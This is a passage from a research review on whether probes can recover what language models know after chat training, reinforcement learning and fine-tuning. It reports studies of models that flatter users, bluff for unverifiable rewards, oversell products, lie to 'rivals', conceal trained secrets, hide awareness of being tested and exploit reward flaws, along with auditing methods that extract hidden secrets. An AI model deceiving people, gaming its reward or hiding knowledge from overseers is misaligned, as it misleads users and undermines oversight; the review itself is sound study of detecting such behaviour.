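Suppose each hidden state consists of two numbers, the first with a variance of 100 and the second with a variance of 0.01, and two probes have weights (1, 5) and (1, −5). The probes' ordinary cosine similarity is −0.92, which suggests they point in nearly opposite directions. But the second number hardly varies, so the probes give almost the same scores, and their similarity adjusted for variance is 0.995. Hidden states in Llama 3.3 70B vary mainly along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions, so ordinary cosine similarity can be badly misleading there too.

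The adjusted measure predicted probe transfer almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity. This is less surprising than it looks, because the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test set, and a probe whose scores correlate strongly with those of a nearly perfect probe must also do well. The measure is still useful as a warning that the angle between probes can be a poor guide to transfer. This may help explain why the angle between base and tuned directions predicted transfer poorly in the experiments on refusal prompts.

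### Base models compared with chat models

In the same experiment, probes trained on ordinary truths did better on sycophantic lying in base models than in chat models. They scored 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and Llama 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The directions for sycophancy and for ordinary truth were also less similar in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues conclude that later training makes models represent sycophantic lying less like other kinds of falsehood.

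The effect is less robust in Qwen 2.5, where it appeared at 7 and 14 billion parameters only when the probes had a much stronger penalty on large weights. A weak penalty lets a probe rely on features that barely vary, so the Qwen result seems to depend on which features the probe can use. Transfer was also already weak in the Llama base models, where a probe scoring 0.74 still ranks about a quarter of lie–truth pairs incorrectly.

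An overseer of the chat model would do better with a probe trained on examples of sycophancy, which detects it almost perfectly, than with a general truth probe, which mostly misses it. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) also reports AUROCs above 0.90 for probes trained and tested on the same kind of sycophancy, in Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In Gemma, a probe trained on agreement with users' opinions still scored 0.87 at detecting agreement with their factual errors, so examples of one kind of sycophancy can help detect another.

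Such examples are fairly easy to collect because the label comes from the model's own earlier answer, so an overseer doesn't need to know the correct one. But for a single question, the overseer could skip the probe and get much the same information by asking again without the user's opinion. A probe is more useful in long conversations, where it is hard to remove the user's influence and rerun everything. The overseer also has to anticipate sycophancy to collect examples of it, and even a broadly trained probe might miss the next unfamiliar kind of lie.

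In these results, two directions are further apart after training, which could happen because either one moved. Ying and colleagues fitted new probes to each version, so we can't tell whether the base model's sycophancy direction would still work in the chat model.

### Whether assistant training is the cause

Ying and colleagues suggest that the separation might explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models, though researchers disagree about whether they are. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) compared base and instruct versions of five models on prompts containing a misleading cue, such as a suggested answer. For four of the five models, the instruct version changed a correct answer on more than 20 times as many prompts as the base version did. The internal signal of the cue was also much weaker in the base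 models, after controlling for question content.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from 741 checkpoints of 30 models. They gave each model a short moral story, such as one about someone who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. They wrote the model's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable", so that every checkpoint started from the same position. The user then either stated the opposite opinion or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. Their measure of yielding is

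S = P(verdict changes | opposing opinion) − P(verdict changes | neutral remark),

averaged over both starting verdicts. The subtraction matters because models often abandon a verdict without any pressure. At the end of OLMo-3 7B's first pretraining stage, the chance of this was 46%.

Most of these models already yielded before post-training. In OLMo-3 7B, S rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps, when instruction data was added late in pretraining. In Apertus 8B, S stayed low until supervised fine-tuning, which raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. S typically rose or fell by 0.11 between the base and final versions.

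The format of the prompt may account for much of the disagreement. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) compared base and tuned models in the same format, on questions that both answered correctly without a cue. In plain text, the OLMo-2 7B base model followed the cue on 33% of questions and the tuned version on 43%. In chat format, four base models rarely answered correctly even without a cue, and for three of them the comparison with the tuned version reversed. A model that rarely answers correctly has few correct answers to change, so a low count of changed answers may be a poor measure of its resistance to pressure.

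The same problem affects the comparison of truth directions. When a base model processes a dialogue between a user and an assistant, it may only be predicting how such a text would continue. Its hidden states could then differ from the chat model's because the prompt is unfamiliar to it. That difference could change how well probes transfer even if chat training had not changed how the model represents truth.

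There is better evidence that post-training determines where a model is sycophantic. Huang and Cai tried to predict which stories would make a finished model yield to pressure, after accounting for its behaviour without pressure. For Tülu-3 8B, using the model's own checkpoint after preference tuning removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while using a different model trained from the same base removed only 19%. In the peanut cookies story, an opposing opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes-3 but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's Instruct model, although both come from Llama 3.1 8B.

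The base model's hidden states contained only a little advance information about this pattern. Adding a linear readout of them removed a further 7% of the error for the finished OLMo-3 7B models and 17% to 18% for the 32B ones. It is therefore plausible that post-training also changes how models represent sycophantic answers, as the Llama results suggest. To show that it does, researchers would need to train one base model in two ways, with and without a reward for agreement, and fit the same probes to identical plain-text prompts after each stage.

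### How much depends on wording and task

Truth probes can fail to transfer even when the model's training stays the same. Besides including the user's opinion, the sycophancy questions are harder than the simple statements, have lettered options, and follow a biography. These differences could explain why transfer was poor in both base and chat models, but they can't easily explain the gap between the two, since both were tested on the same questions.

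*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* measured the effects of wording and difficulty in four instruction-tuned models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B. Its factual tasks all concern the locations of cities, so harder tasks need no new kind of knowledge. The simplest task involves a single fact, such as whether Paris is in France. Harder ones combine two such facts or involve the number of cities in a list that are in, for example, Germany. The arithmetic tasks have one, two or three operations.

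An instruction to judge correctness changed how well the direction transferred between tasks, as well as the direction itself. At layer 25, a probe trained on single additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions averaged 0.96 on simple facts about cities when the prompt contained only the statement, and 1.0 when the instruction was added. For a probe trained on two-step arithmetic, transfer was weak without the instruction and averaged 0.96 with it. Results were consistent when both prompts ended with the same punctuation mark, so the last token doesn't explain the difference.

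Differences in difficulty limited transfer more. A probe trained on statements about two cities scored 0.57 on statements that count cities in a list of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. Truth was still partly readable in the harder statements, but along a different direction. Transfer from two-step to three-step arithmetic stayed below 0.65. Harder statements are also longer, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of length and difficulty.

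Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, changed only the surface of each statement. They added typos or stray punctuation, negated it, rearranged it into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translated it into French or Spanish. They measured how unusual the result was by its perplexity,

PPL = exp[−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁)],

where u₁ to u_N are the tokens. A model that gives every token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. The experimenters trained a new probe on each altered version of the data, so a falling score can't come from an old probe looking in the wrong direction.

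On simple true and false statements, probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct initially scored 0.96 or higher and generally got worse as perplexity rose. The model's own true-or-false judgements declined faster than the probes' scores. Translating the statements lowered scores without raising perplexity, while negating them had no effect on the retrained probes. Earlier failures on negated statements therefore seem to come from reusing probes without retraining them, rather than from the model failing to represent whether those statements are true.

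The study includes one matched pair, OLMo 7B and its instruction-tuned version. For linear probes on simple statements, the slope of AUROC against perplexity was −0.79 for the base model and −0.84 for the tuned one, each with a standard error of 0.14. Assistant training seems to have made little difference to this fragility. Haller and colleagues conclude that models learn shallow representations tied to familiar phrasing. But they chose the best layer using the original statements and probed the same layer for the altered ones. If the model needs more layers to interpret a garbled sentence, the sentence's truth could become readable in a later layer, which this experiment would miss.

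Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, are more optimistic about transfer. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on negated ones. Transfer failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B, but worked on four in Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, and on five in Llama 3.1 70B. The counts were the same for the chat versions, except at 70 billion parameters, where transfer worked on all six topics in the Instruct model. Capability seems to matter more here than assistant training. However, they count any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar because 0.5 is chance.

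They also checked that the probes weren't learning the facts on their own. On statements about animals, probes fitted to a Llama 3.1 8B with random weights scored between 0.50 and 0.58, while probes fitted to the trained model scored 1.0. Probes trained on simple statements also transferred to statements joined by "and" or "or" and to questions from MMLU and TriviaQA. On MMLU they generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself, so multiple-choice questions do not in themselves prevent transfer.

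As a practical test, Bao and colleagues used a probe to filter 20 sampled answers to each TriviaQA question. Accuracy was 55.3% before filtering and 64.1% among the 80% of answers that the probe accepted. These figures imply that the filter kept about 93% of the correct answers but removed only about 35% of the wrong ones.

The optimistic and pessimistic results are mostly compatible. Bao and colleagues didn't test counting or multi-step arithmetic, where *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found the worst failures. The failures on negation that they found in Llama 3.1 8B may come from their choice of layer. They used layer 12, where the other study found that a direction sensitive to negation explained as much of the truth-related variation as a general one did. By the middle layers, the general direction dominated.

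### What a model favours and what it asserts

Sycophancy can make a model's assertions differ from what it would otherwise answer. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a more general phenomenon, bullshit, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech produced with indifference to truth. They measure it by comparing a model's claims with its internal probabilities.

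Let p be the probability that the model gives to a statement being true when it answers a multiple-choice question about it, and let y be 1 if the model asserts the statement to a user and 0 if it denies it. The bullshit index is

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|, with r(p, y) = [(μ₁ − μ₀)/σ_p] √(q(1 − q)).

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average values of p for asserted and denied statements, σ_p is the standard deviation of p, and q is the share of statements asserted. An index near 0 means that claims closely follow p. Systematic lying also gives a low index, because a liar's claims depend on the truth as much as an honest speaker's do.

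The main test simulates a shop where an assistant has private information about a product. This information confirms that the product has the feature a customer wants, rules it out, or leaves it unspecified. Liang and colleagues compared Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of preference tuning that here rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature.

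| Assistant's information | Before RLHF (%) | After RLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| Unspecified | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8 | 67.9 |

The index rose by 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.216 to 0.355. Liang and colleagues interpret this as a loss of commitment to reporting the truth, not as confusion about what is true. On this reading, the training hid the information from customers, but a multiple-choice question could still recover it.

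The index is a weak basis for that interpretation, because it can rise even when claims still depend entirely on p. Suppose p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the model asserts every statement with p above 0.5. The index is then 0.13. If training lowers the threshold to 0.1, the index rises to 0.48, although p still determines every claim. A model that asserts statements it rates as unlikely is dishonest, but it isn't indifferent to the truth if it still withholds the least likely ones. The threshold may have fallen in a similar way in the shop, where the share of positive claims rose from 40% to 83% across the three conditions.

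It is also doubtful that p measures belief. It comes from the model's output, which RLHF trains, so RLHF could change how the model answers multiple-choice questions. An independent measure would need to read the hidden states, as experiments with frozen and refitted probes do. The increase in false claims doesn't depend on the index, but it comes from a reward that encourages overselling, whereas most developers also train their assistants to be accurate.

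Even an excellent truth probe that checks each statement would miss some of the misleading replies, because they contain nothing false. After RLHF, the assistant paltered more often, meaning it misled with statements that were literally true, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. In a regression on customers' outcomes, the estimated harm from paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89, a larger increase than for any other tactic measured.

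## Probes before and after reinforcement learning

The assistant in the simulated shop learned to oversell because its reward came from satisfied customers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the customer with a program that checks each answer, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests. But a program can check only some kinds of answers, and developers still have to decide how to reward the rest.

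Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for the right answer to a mathematics problem and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right gets 0.1 on average and "I don't know" gets 0, so training favours the guess however unsure the model is. If a wrong answer gets −λ instead, a guess that is right with probability p gets p − (1 − p)λ on average. This is negative when λ exceeds p/(1 − p), or about 0.11 for the 10% guess, and training then favours "I don't know".

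Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a case that is harder to fix with a penalty. A model judges whether a Python function is correct. It can answer BUGGY and give an input on which the function fails, which a program can confirm. It can also answer CORRECT, but tests can't confirm that a function always works. If the model is rewarded for answering CORRECT whenever the tests find no failure, it is also rewarded when they miss a bug. Bottman and Oblomkov call a CORRECT answer in that case a bluff.

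### When bluffing pays

Let b be the reward for the unchecked verdict, r the reward for a confirmed counterexample, and p the probability that the model's counterexample passes the check. On a buggy function, a bluff always earns b, while an honest attempt earns pr on average.

The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples eight answers to each prompt and raises the probability of those that earn more than the group's average reward. A bluff earns b = 0.6, while an attempt earns pr = 0.77 × 0.62 = 0.48 on average. In a group of four bluffs and four attempts, the average is 0.54, so a bluff is typically 0.06 above it and an attempt 0.06 below, and training favours the bluff. Honesty should survive if pr/b is greater than 1, and checking this before training requires measuring only p.

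Most of the tests use Datalog, a simple logic language, in place of code. The model gets a list of facts and rules and must decide whether a goal follows from them. It is supposed to support the answer DERIVABLE with a proof, and UNDERIVABLE with a list of everything that does follow. The reward is 1 for a valid proof, 0.6 for DERIVABLE without one, r for UNDERIVABLE with a valid list, and 0 for UNDERIVABLE with an invalid list. Datalog has an exact checker for both answers, so rewarding unproved claims is a deliberate imitation of the problem with code.

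Honesty here is the share of underivable problems that the model labels UNDERIVABLE. A run survives if it ends with at least 60% honesty and collapses if it ends with 20% or less. Among the values of pr/b at which every run collapsed or every run survived, the table shows those closest to the threshold. "Sharpened" models had an earlier round of reinforcement learning that rewarded only valid proofs and lists.

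| Task | Starting model | p | All collapse at | All survive at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, proofs two levels deep | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Same, sharpened | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, proofs three levels deep | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Same, sharpened | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.77 | No collapse seen | 1.07 |
| Code | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code | Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
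| School mathematics | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse. When pr/b was 0.80, honesty on the two-level problems fell from 99% to 2% or less within 40 training steps. In the mathematics task, the model gets the guaranteed reward for answering "I don't know", so collapse means claiming ignorance. With a penalty four times the threshold, the model declined to answer at least 99% of problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

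Some runs survived slightly below the threshold of 1 because p rises during training. The checker rewards only valid attempts, so the model gets better at making them, and honesty recovers if this happens before attempts become too rare. In four runs at 0.95, honesty first fell to between 6% and 48%, then rose to between 68% and 85% by the end. As a control, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random with probability p. The expected reward was the same at the start, but the model had no incentive to get better at valid attempts. Below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed, while five of the nine matching checker runs survived.

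The simple rule also ignores the problems on which the unchecked verdict is right. Learning to answer CORRECT on correct functions makes the model more likely to say it about buggy ones too. The fuller condition for a training step to increase honesty is

p̃r/b > 1 + κ, with κ = s · W_o c / (W_t b).

Let h be the probability that the model answers BUGGY. Each function has weight h(1 − h), which is largest when the model is undecided. W_t is the sum of these weights over buggy functions, W_o is the sum over correct ones, and p̃ is the average of p using these weights. The average loss from wrongly answering BUGGY is c, and s measures how strongly an update on correct functions changes the verdict on buggy ones. For the Qwen coder before training, W_o/W_t is 1.04, s is 0.89 and c equals b, so κ is about 0.92. With these values, honesty rises from the start only if pr/b, calculated with the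 unweighted p, exceeds about 2.1.

As the model settles its answers on the correct functions, κ shrinks, so in runs with a ratio between the two thresholds, the detection rate for buggy functions should fall and then recover. At a ratio of 1.25, the coder's detection rate fell from 66% to 0%, then climbed back to 39% by the end of training. Rewarding BUGGY too much causes the opposite error. At a ratio of 3, the coder recognized only 45% of correct functions as correct, down from 80% before training.

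The rule works well for such a simple calculation, but most of the values in the table come from one or two runs, and the largest model has 3.8 billion parameters. The rule also requires a measurable p. A developer can measure how often counterexamples pass a check, but open-ended conversation may have no equivalent.

### What a frozen probe finds after the collapse

A model that answers DERIVABLE to every problem might no longer be able to tell derivable problems from underivable ones. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this with a linear probe fitted before reinforcement learning. The probe used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the goal was derivable, and at the chosen layer it was 99% accurate on two-level problems. They made each underivable problem by changing one item in one rule of a derivable problem, so the probe couldn't rely on length or the number of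 rules.

They then applied the frozen probe to the trained models and compared it with refitted probes. The table shows five of the two-level runs.

| Run | Honest answers (%) | Refitted probe accuracy (%) | Frozen probe accuracy (%) | Frozen probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker, pr/b = 0.40 | 0 | 97.5 | 50.8 | 0.916 |
| Checker, pr/b = 0.80 | 0 | 97.5 | 64.2 | 0.976 |
| Lottery, pr/b = 0.95 | 1 | 97.9 | 72.5 | 0.987 |
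| Checker, pr/b = 0.95 | 68 | 97.9 | 91.2 | 0.998 |
| Checker, pr/b = 3.00 | 100 | 99.6 | 99.2 | 1.000 |

In all ten collapsed two-level runs, the frozen probe still ranked most derivable problems above underivable ones, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99. Its accuracy was much lower because the scores had shifted. The probe classifies a problem as derivable if it scores above 0. Underivable problems averaged between −9 and −18 in the honest runs. In the collapsed runs they averaged between +2 and +13, compared with +22 to +27 for derivable problems, and the probe misclassified most of them as derivable.

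Training therefore hid the knowledge without destroying it, and the probe's old direction still worked. But an overseer who installed the probe before training and kept its cutoff would have misclassified 55% to 98% of the underivable problems as derivable, in agreement with the model's false answers. A new cutoff would correct most of these errors, but choosing one requires some labelled examples from the trained model.

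The result was similar on three-level problems, though the probe was less accurate to begin with. Its accuracy was 90% before reinforcement learning, and its AUROC was between 0.895 and 0.953 in the six collapsed runs.

The reward may have helped preserve this information. A valid proof still received a reward of 1, compared with 0.6 for an unproved claim, so even a model that always answered DERIVABLE got a higher reward by working out a proof where one existed. The code task has no such incentive because CORRECT receives the same reward on every function, so training on it might do less to keep a model checking for bugs. The probe results cover only Datalog, so they don't show whether this happens.

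It is also somewhat unclear what the frozen probe was reading. The two-level model was almost perfectly honest before training, so "the goal is derivable" and "the model is about to answer DERIVABLE" were nearly the same label in the probe's training data. The probe's scores later shifted in the same direction as the model's answers, which suggests that it partly tracked the answer. After the collapse, the model gave the same answer to almost every problem, so the answer alone can't explain the remaining separation. But the model might still have leaned slightly less towards DERIVABLE when the goal was underivable, and a probe could detect that.

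### Allies, rivals and two meanings of one probe

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game to separate the truth from the expected answer. The system prompt gives the model the value of a secret flag, either 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the flag's value. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. It answers with one of two letters whose meanings change on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by predicting a particular letter.

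Suppose one probe reads the flag and another reads the answer that the game prescribes.

| Speaker | True flag | Prescribed answer | Flag probe's output | Answer probe's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An experimenter who fits a probe only on ally trials can't tell which of these two probes they have, because the training labels are identical, as they were for the Alice questions with the quirky models. On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

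Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B on this game with rewards until it lied to rivals on every test trial. At the final layer, a probe fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs. A score this close to 0 means that the probe still separates the flag's two values, but in reverse. If the model had erased the truth, the score would be about 0.5, as in the two-number example. When scored against the prescribed answer instead of the flag, the same probe has an AUROC of 0.994.

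Reversing the probe's output would correct it for rivals but make it wrong for allies, so an overseer would need to know in advance when the model was lying. Jayabahu instead fitted a probe on ally and rival trials together, labelled with the true flag, and it scored 1.000 on rival trials in all three runs. The flag is 1 when the speaker is an ally and the prescribed answer is 1, or when the speaker is a rival and the prescribed answer is 0. No weighted sum of role and answer can separate those cases from the other two, so the hidden states must contain something else that tracks the flag.

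The probe may only be reading a copy of the flag's value, which the prompt states. In a harder version, the model had to work out the flag by comparing the lengths of two queues. In a Gemma model instructed to lie, the mixed probe could read a stated flag by layer 4, but with the inferred flag it stayed at chance up to layer 16 and later reached 1.000. The delay suggests that the probe was reading the model's inference rather than a copied word. However, this model lied to rivals only about half the time, and three attempts to train the behaviour with rewards failed.

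The mixed probe also had about twice as many training examples as the ally probe, and it needed labelled examples of the model lying, which an overseer won't have before catching the model in a lie. Reading earlier layers is a partial remedy. In the reward-trained Gemma, the ally probe worked up to and including layer 16 and reversed only in later layers. Similarly, middle layers were often the best place to read the truth in the quirky models.

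### Gemma, Llama and the effect of refitting

A Llama 3.1 8B instructed by its system prompt to lie to rivals gave almost the opposite result to the reward-trained Gemma. In a simpler version of the game without the changing letters, a probe fitted on ally trials scored between 0.985 and 0.998 on rival trials. The probe score for a Llama trained with rewards on the same version was 0.000. These results could suggest that reward training prevents probes from recovering the truth, while instructions do not.

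Jayabahu rejects that conclusion because the two Llama models behaved differently. The instructed model lied in only 73.5% of trials with rivals and told the truth in 90.2% of trials with allies. In eight pairs of Gemma and Qwen models where the instructed and reward-trained versions both followed the rules perfectly, both versions scored 0.000.

How reliably a model follows the rules seems to matter more than how it learned them. Every recorded model that answered allies truthfully at least 98% of the time and lied to rivals at least 99% of the time had a score of 0.056 or less. In three Llama training runs, the final-layer probe was still perfect when the model lied on 90% of rival trials, but reversed abruptly as lying became almost universal. In the middle layers, the score never fell below 0.86.

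Refitting can produce a reversal even when the model's weights don't change. Jayabahu gave the instructed Llama 14 different system prompts and fitted a new probe on the ally trials for each prompt. These probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials. A single frozen probe, fitted under another prompt, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same trials. For the prompt with the lowest refitted score, both probes were perfect on ally trials, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986.

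Here the refitted probe did worse than the frozen one because its labels allowed it to learn the wrong thing. This complicates the usual comparison, in which a refitted probe that beats a frozen one is evidence that information has moved. But frozen probes from the version with a stated flag scored as low as 0.282 when Gemma had to infer the flag, while refitted mixed probes reached 1.000. Experimenters therefore need both kinds of probe, fitted on examples where truth and the expected answer differ.

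Jayabahu also cites two published scores below chance for deception probes, 0.374 for models prompted to deceive and 0.376 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The game shows that such scores alone don't establish that a model no longer represents the truth, though the same confusion may not have caused these two.

### A direction that rotates

Reinforcement learning might also change the probe's direction. Shaheen Nabi tested this in *Beyond Fixed Directions* by comparing Qwen3-0.6B with a public version that someone else had trained with GRPO on school mathematics. The probes separated 200 mathematics problems from 200 trivia questions of similar length. Probes fitted separately to each model had an AUROC of 1.00, but the cosine similarity between their directions averaged only 0.445 across the 28 layers, an angle of about 64 degrees. Near layer 15 it fell to 0.17, or about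 80 degrees.

Nabi concludes that the information persists while its geometry changes. That seems right for these prompts, but they are easy to classify. A classifier that counted words, without using the model, reached 0.991, so a refitted probe could stay nearly perfect just by detecting words.

The angle is also hard to interpret when the two groups are so easy to separate, because many directions then work equally well. Even within one unchanged model, the directions found by two standard methods had an average cosine similarity of 0.85, which is an angle of about 32 degrees. The variance-adjusted similarity that Ying and colleagues used would better indicate whether the old probe still works, and testing the old probe directly would be better still. In the two-number example, a frozen probe would still score about 0.90 after a 64-degree rotation.

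Directions rotated much less in other models. In OLMo, the direction for recognising tests rotated by under 4 degrees between supervised fine-tuning and the end of reinforcement learning. The two studies differ in model, property and training, so neither figure is a safe estimate for another model. The frozen Datalog probe provides more direct evidence about a property close to truth, and its direction remained useful in every run.

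### Losing the words "I don't know"

Supervised fine-tuning can produce a similar gap between what a model represents and what it expresses. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts. Afterwards the model more often invented answers to unanswerable questions. They also fitted logistic regression probes on the original model to separate answerable from unanswerable questions in FalseQA, a test built on false premises. These probes still had high AUROCs when applied unchanged to the fine-tuned model, after both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

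Shi and colleagues infer that the model still recognises the limits of its knowledge but no longer reports them. The probe results support part of this, because the direction that separated the two sets of questions before reinforcement learning still separates them afterwards. But a question with a false premise often sounds odd, so a probe could detect the oddness without detecting what the model knows.

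Their second piece of evidence is that honesty recovered after just 60 steps of training on examples that included "I don't know". Such training can also make a model refuse all kinds of questions more often. After a full training run, the F1 score for identifying unanswerable FalseQA questions rose from 56.5 to 68.6, but the gap between refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions shrank from 23.3 to 20.9 percentage points. The average gap across five tests grew only from 31.1 to 33.4 points.

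Shi and colleagues got better results with a repair method. They found neurons that mattered for admitting ignorance but not for HotpotQA, restored their original weights, and adjusted those weights to fit the rest of the network. The average refusal gap rose to 42.6 points, while accuracy on HotpotQA barely changed (30.7% to 30.3%). This is useful in practice, but it is weak evidence that the knowledge had survived in the fine-tuned model, because restoring the old weights could also bring back something that fine-tuning had destroyed. The frozen probe is better evidence because it leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged.

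### Larger and deployed models

Most of these experiments use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. *Did you lie?* tested lie detectors, including two activation probes, on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When prompts induced the lies, all the detectors did better on more capable models, so size alone doesn't seem to make lies harder to detect. The activation probes did much worse on models that the researchers had trained to lie.

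*Telling FIBS* covers nine models, including the large open-weight Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5-397B. On politically motivated falsehoods, its best type of probe had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.89 for an ensemble of linear probes. In another test, a model answered a multiple-choice question and was then pressed to change its answer. Probes could detect whether the later answer matched the original one when the model's written reasoning was removed. This design helps with the problem Jayabahu describes, because pressure makes the model's stated answer differ from its original one.

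*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that Anthropic used to examine Claude Opus 4.6's internal states before releasing it. One language model turns a hidden state into a written description, and a second tries to reconstruct the hidden state from that description. Reinforcement learning trains both to make the reconstruction accurate. The descriptions revealed cases where Claude appeared to believe it was being tested but didn't say so.

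Unlike a truth probe, this method doesn't require the investigator to choose a property in advance. But its training rewards only reconstruction, so a description can be plausible without being faithful to the model's computation. The researchers therefore checked their case studies with other methods.

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has sections on measuring the model's unspoken awareness of being tested and on suppressing the internal representations behind it. According to *Section 4a*, a second-hand summary of the card, investigators regularly found internal signs of concealment and rule-breaking when the model misbehaved, even when its written reasoning gave no hint of them. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes can detect a clear internal signal when models exploit flaws in their reward. Work by Fel and colleagues and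 by Taufeeque and colleagues (both 2026) suggests that if developers also use probe scores in training, the probes' later reliability depends on how the training uses them.

These signals concern concealment, cheating and test awareness, which a model could represent without representing whether a particular claim is true. No developer appears to have published scores for both a frozen and a refitted truth probe before and after a production model's reinforcement learning. For closed models, only the developers have the intermediate checkpoints needed for that comparison.

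## Models trained to conceal or to forget

Researchers can measure how well a method uncovers a concealed fact only if they already know the fact, and for a production model they usually don't. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, therefore trained models to use a fact they had chosen but deny knowing it when asked. Unlike the quirky models, which had to answer truthfully whenever Alice appeared, these models were never trained to state what they had learned. Other researchers have tried to make models forget facts. Both kinds of training are harder tests of recoverability than ordinary assistant training because they are meant to make information inaccessible, which assistant training does only as a side effect.

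### Three models with a secret

One model, based on Gemma 2 9B, plays Taboo, giving hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never stating it. The word doesn't appear in the training data, so the model has to infer it from example hints. Another Gemma model gives advice suited to a user of one gender while denying that it knows the user's gender. A model based on Llama 3.3 70B follows an encoded instruction in its prompt, such as "reply in three sentences", and refuses to reveal it.

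All three models had learned their secrets. On tasks that depend on the secret, they scored about as well as the original models did with the secret in the prompt.

A smaller language model then acted as the auditor. Cywiński and colleagues told it what kind of secret to look for and allowed it one guess, or five for the encoded instruction. In the easier test, the auditor received an ordinary conversation, which could reveal the secret. In the harder test, the prompt was a direct request for the secret, which the audited model usually refused, leaving the auditor no clue in the response.

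The most effective methods needed no access to the model's internals. They changed the form of the conversation so that the model continued a text instead of replying as the assistant that had learned to deny the secret. On the harder test, they raised the auditor's success rate above 90% for both the user's gender and the encoded instruction. Very little worked on Taboo, partly because training had strongly suppressed the secret word, though combinations of methods did notably better.

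Cywiński and colleagues also gave the auditor information from the model's hidden states, using the logit lens or a sparse autoencoder. The logit lens treats a middle layer's hidden state as if it were the final one and lists the tokens it would predict. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a hidden state into a small number of features, which people or other models can label. On ordinary conversations, this information raised the auditor's success rate in most settings. The same information from the models before secret-keeping training generally didn't help, so the signal came from that training. When the prompt asked for the secret directly, the hidden-state methods still helped with gender and the encoded instruction, though less than the best questioning methods, and they helped little on Taboo.

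A model can refuse to reveal a secret word without retrieving it, so its hidden states during a refusal may contain little information about the word. An investigator who suspects that a model is hiding something should probe it on prompts where it has to use the secret, such as a request for a hint.

### Readers that answer in plain language

A linear probe answers one question, which the experimenter must choose before training it. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) instead trained a language model, the reader, to answer open-ended questions about another model's hidden states. For each training example, they gave the target model a prompt that set a persona or something similar, recorded its hidden states, and trained the reader to answer a question about the prompted persona from those states. The reader did better than competing probes at tasks such as uncovering a hidden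 system prompt, but how well such readers generalize is an open problem, according to Barez and colleagues.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers on a wider mix of about a million examples. These included yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting the words just before or after the tokens whose states the reader receives. To insert a hidden state v at a position where the reader's own state is h, they compute

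h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

where the double bars stand for a vector's length. The inserted vector keeps its direction but takes on the length of the state it joins, so states from different layers have a comparable influence.

They tested these readers on the secret-keeping models. The reader was right 59% of the time on the encoded instruction, compared with 52% for the best earlier internal method, and 21% of the time on Taboo, compared with 4%. Questioning methods still did better on the encoded instruction, but the reader needed only one plain question.

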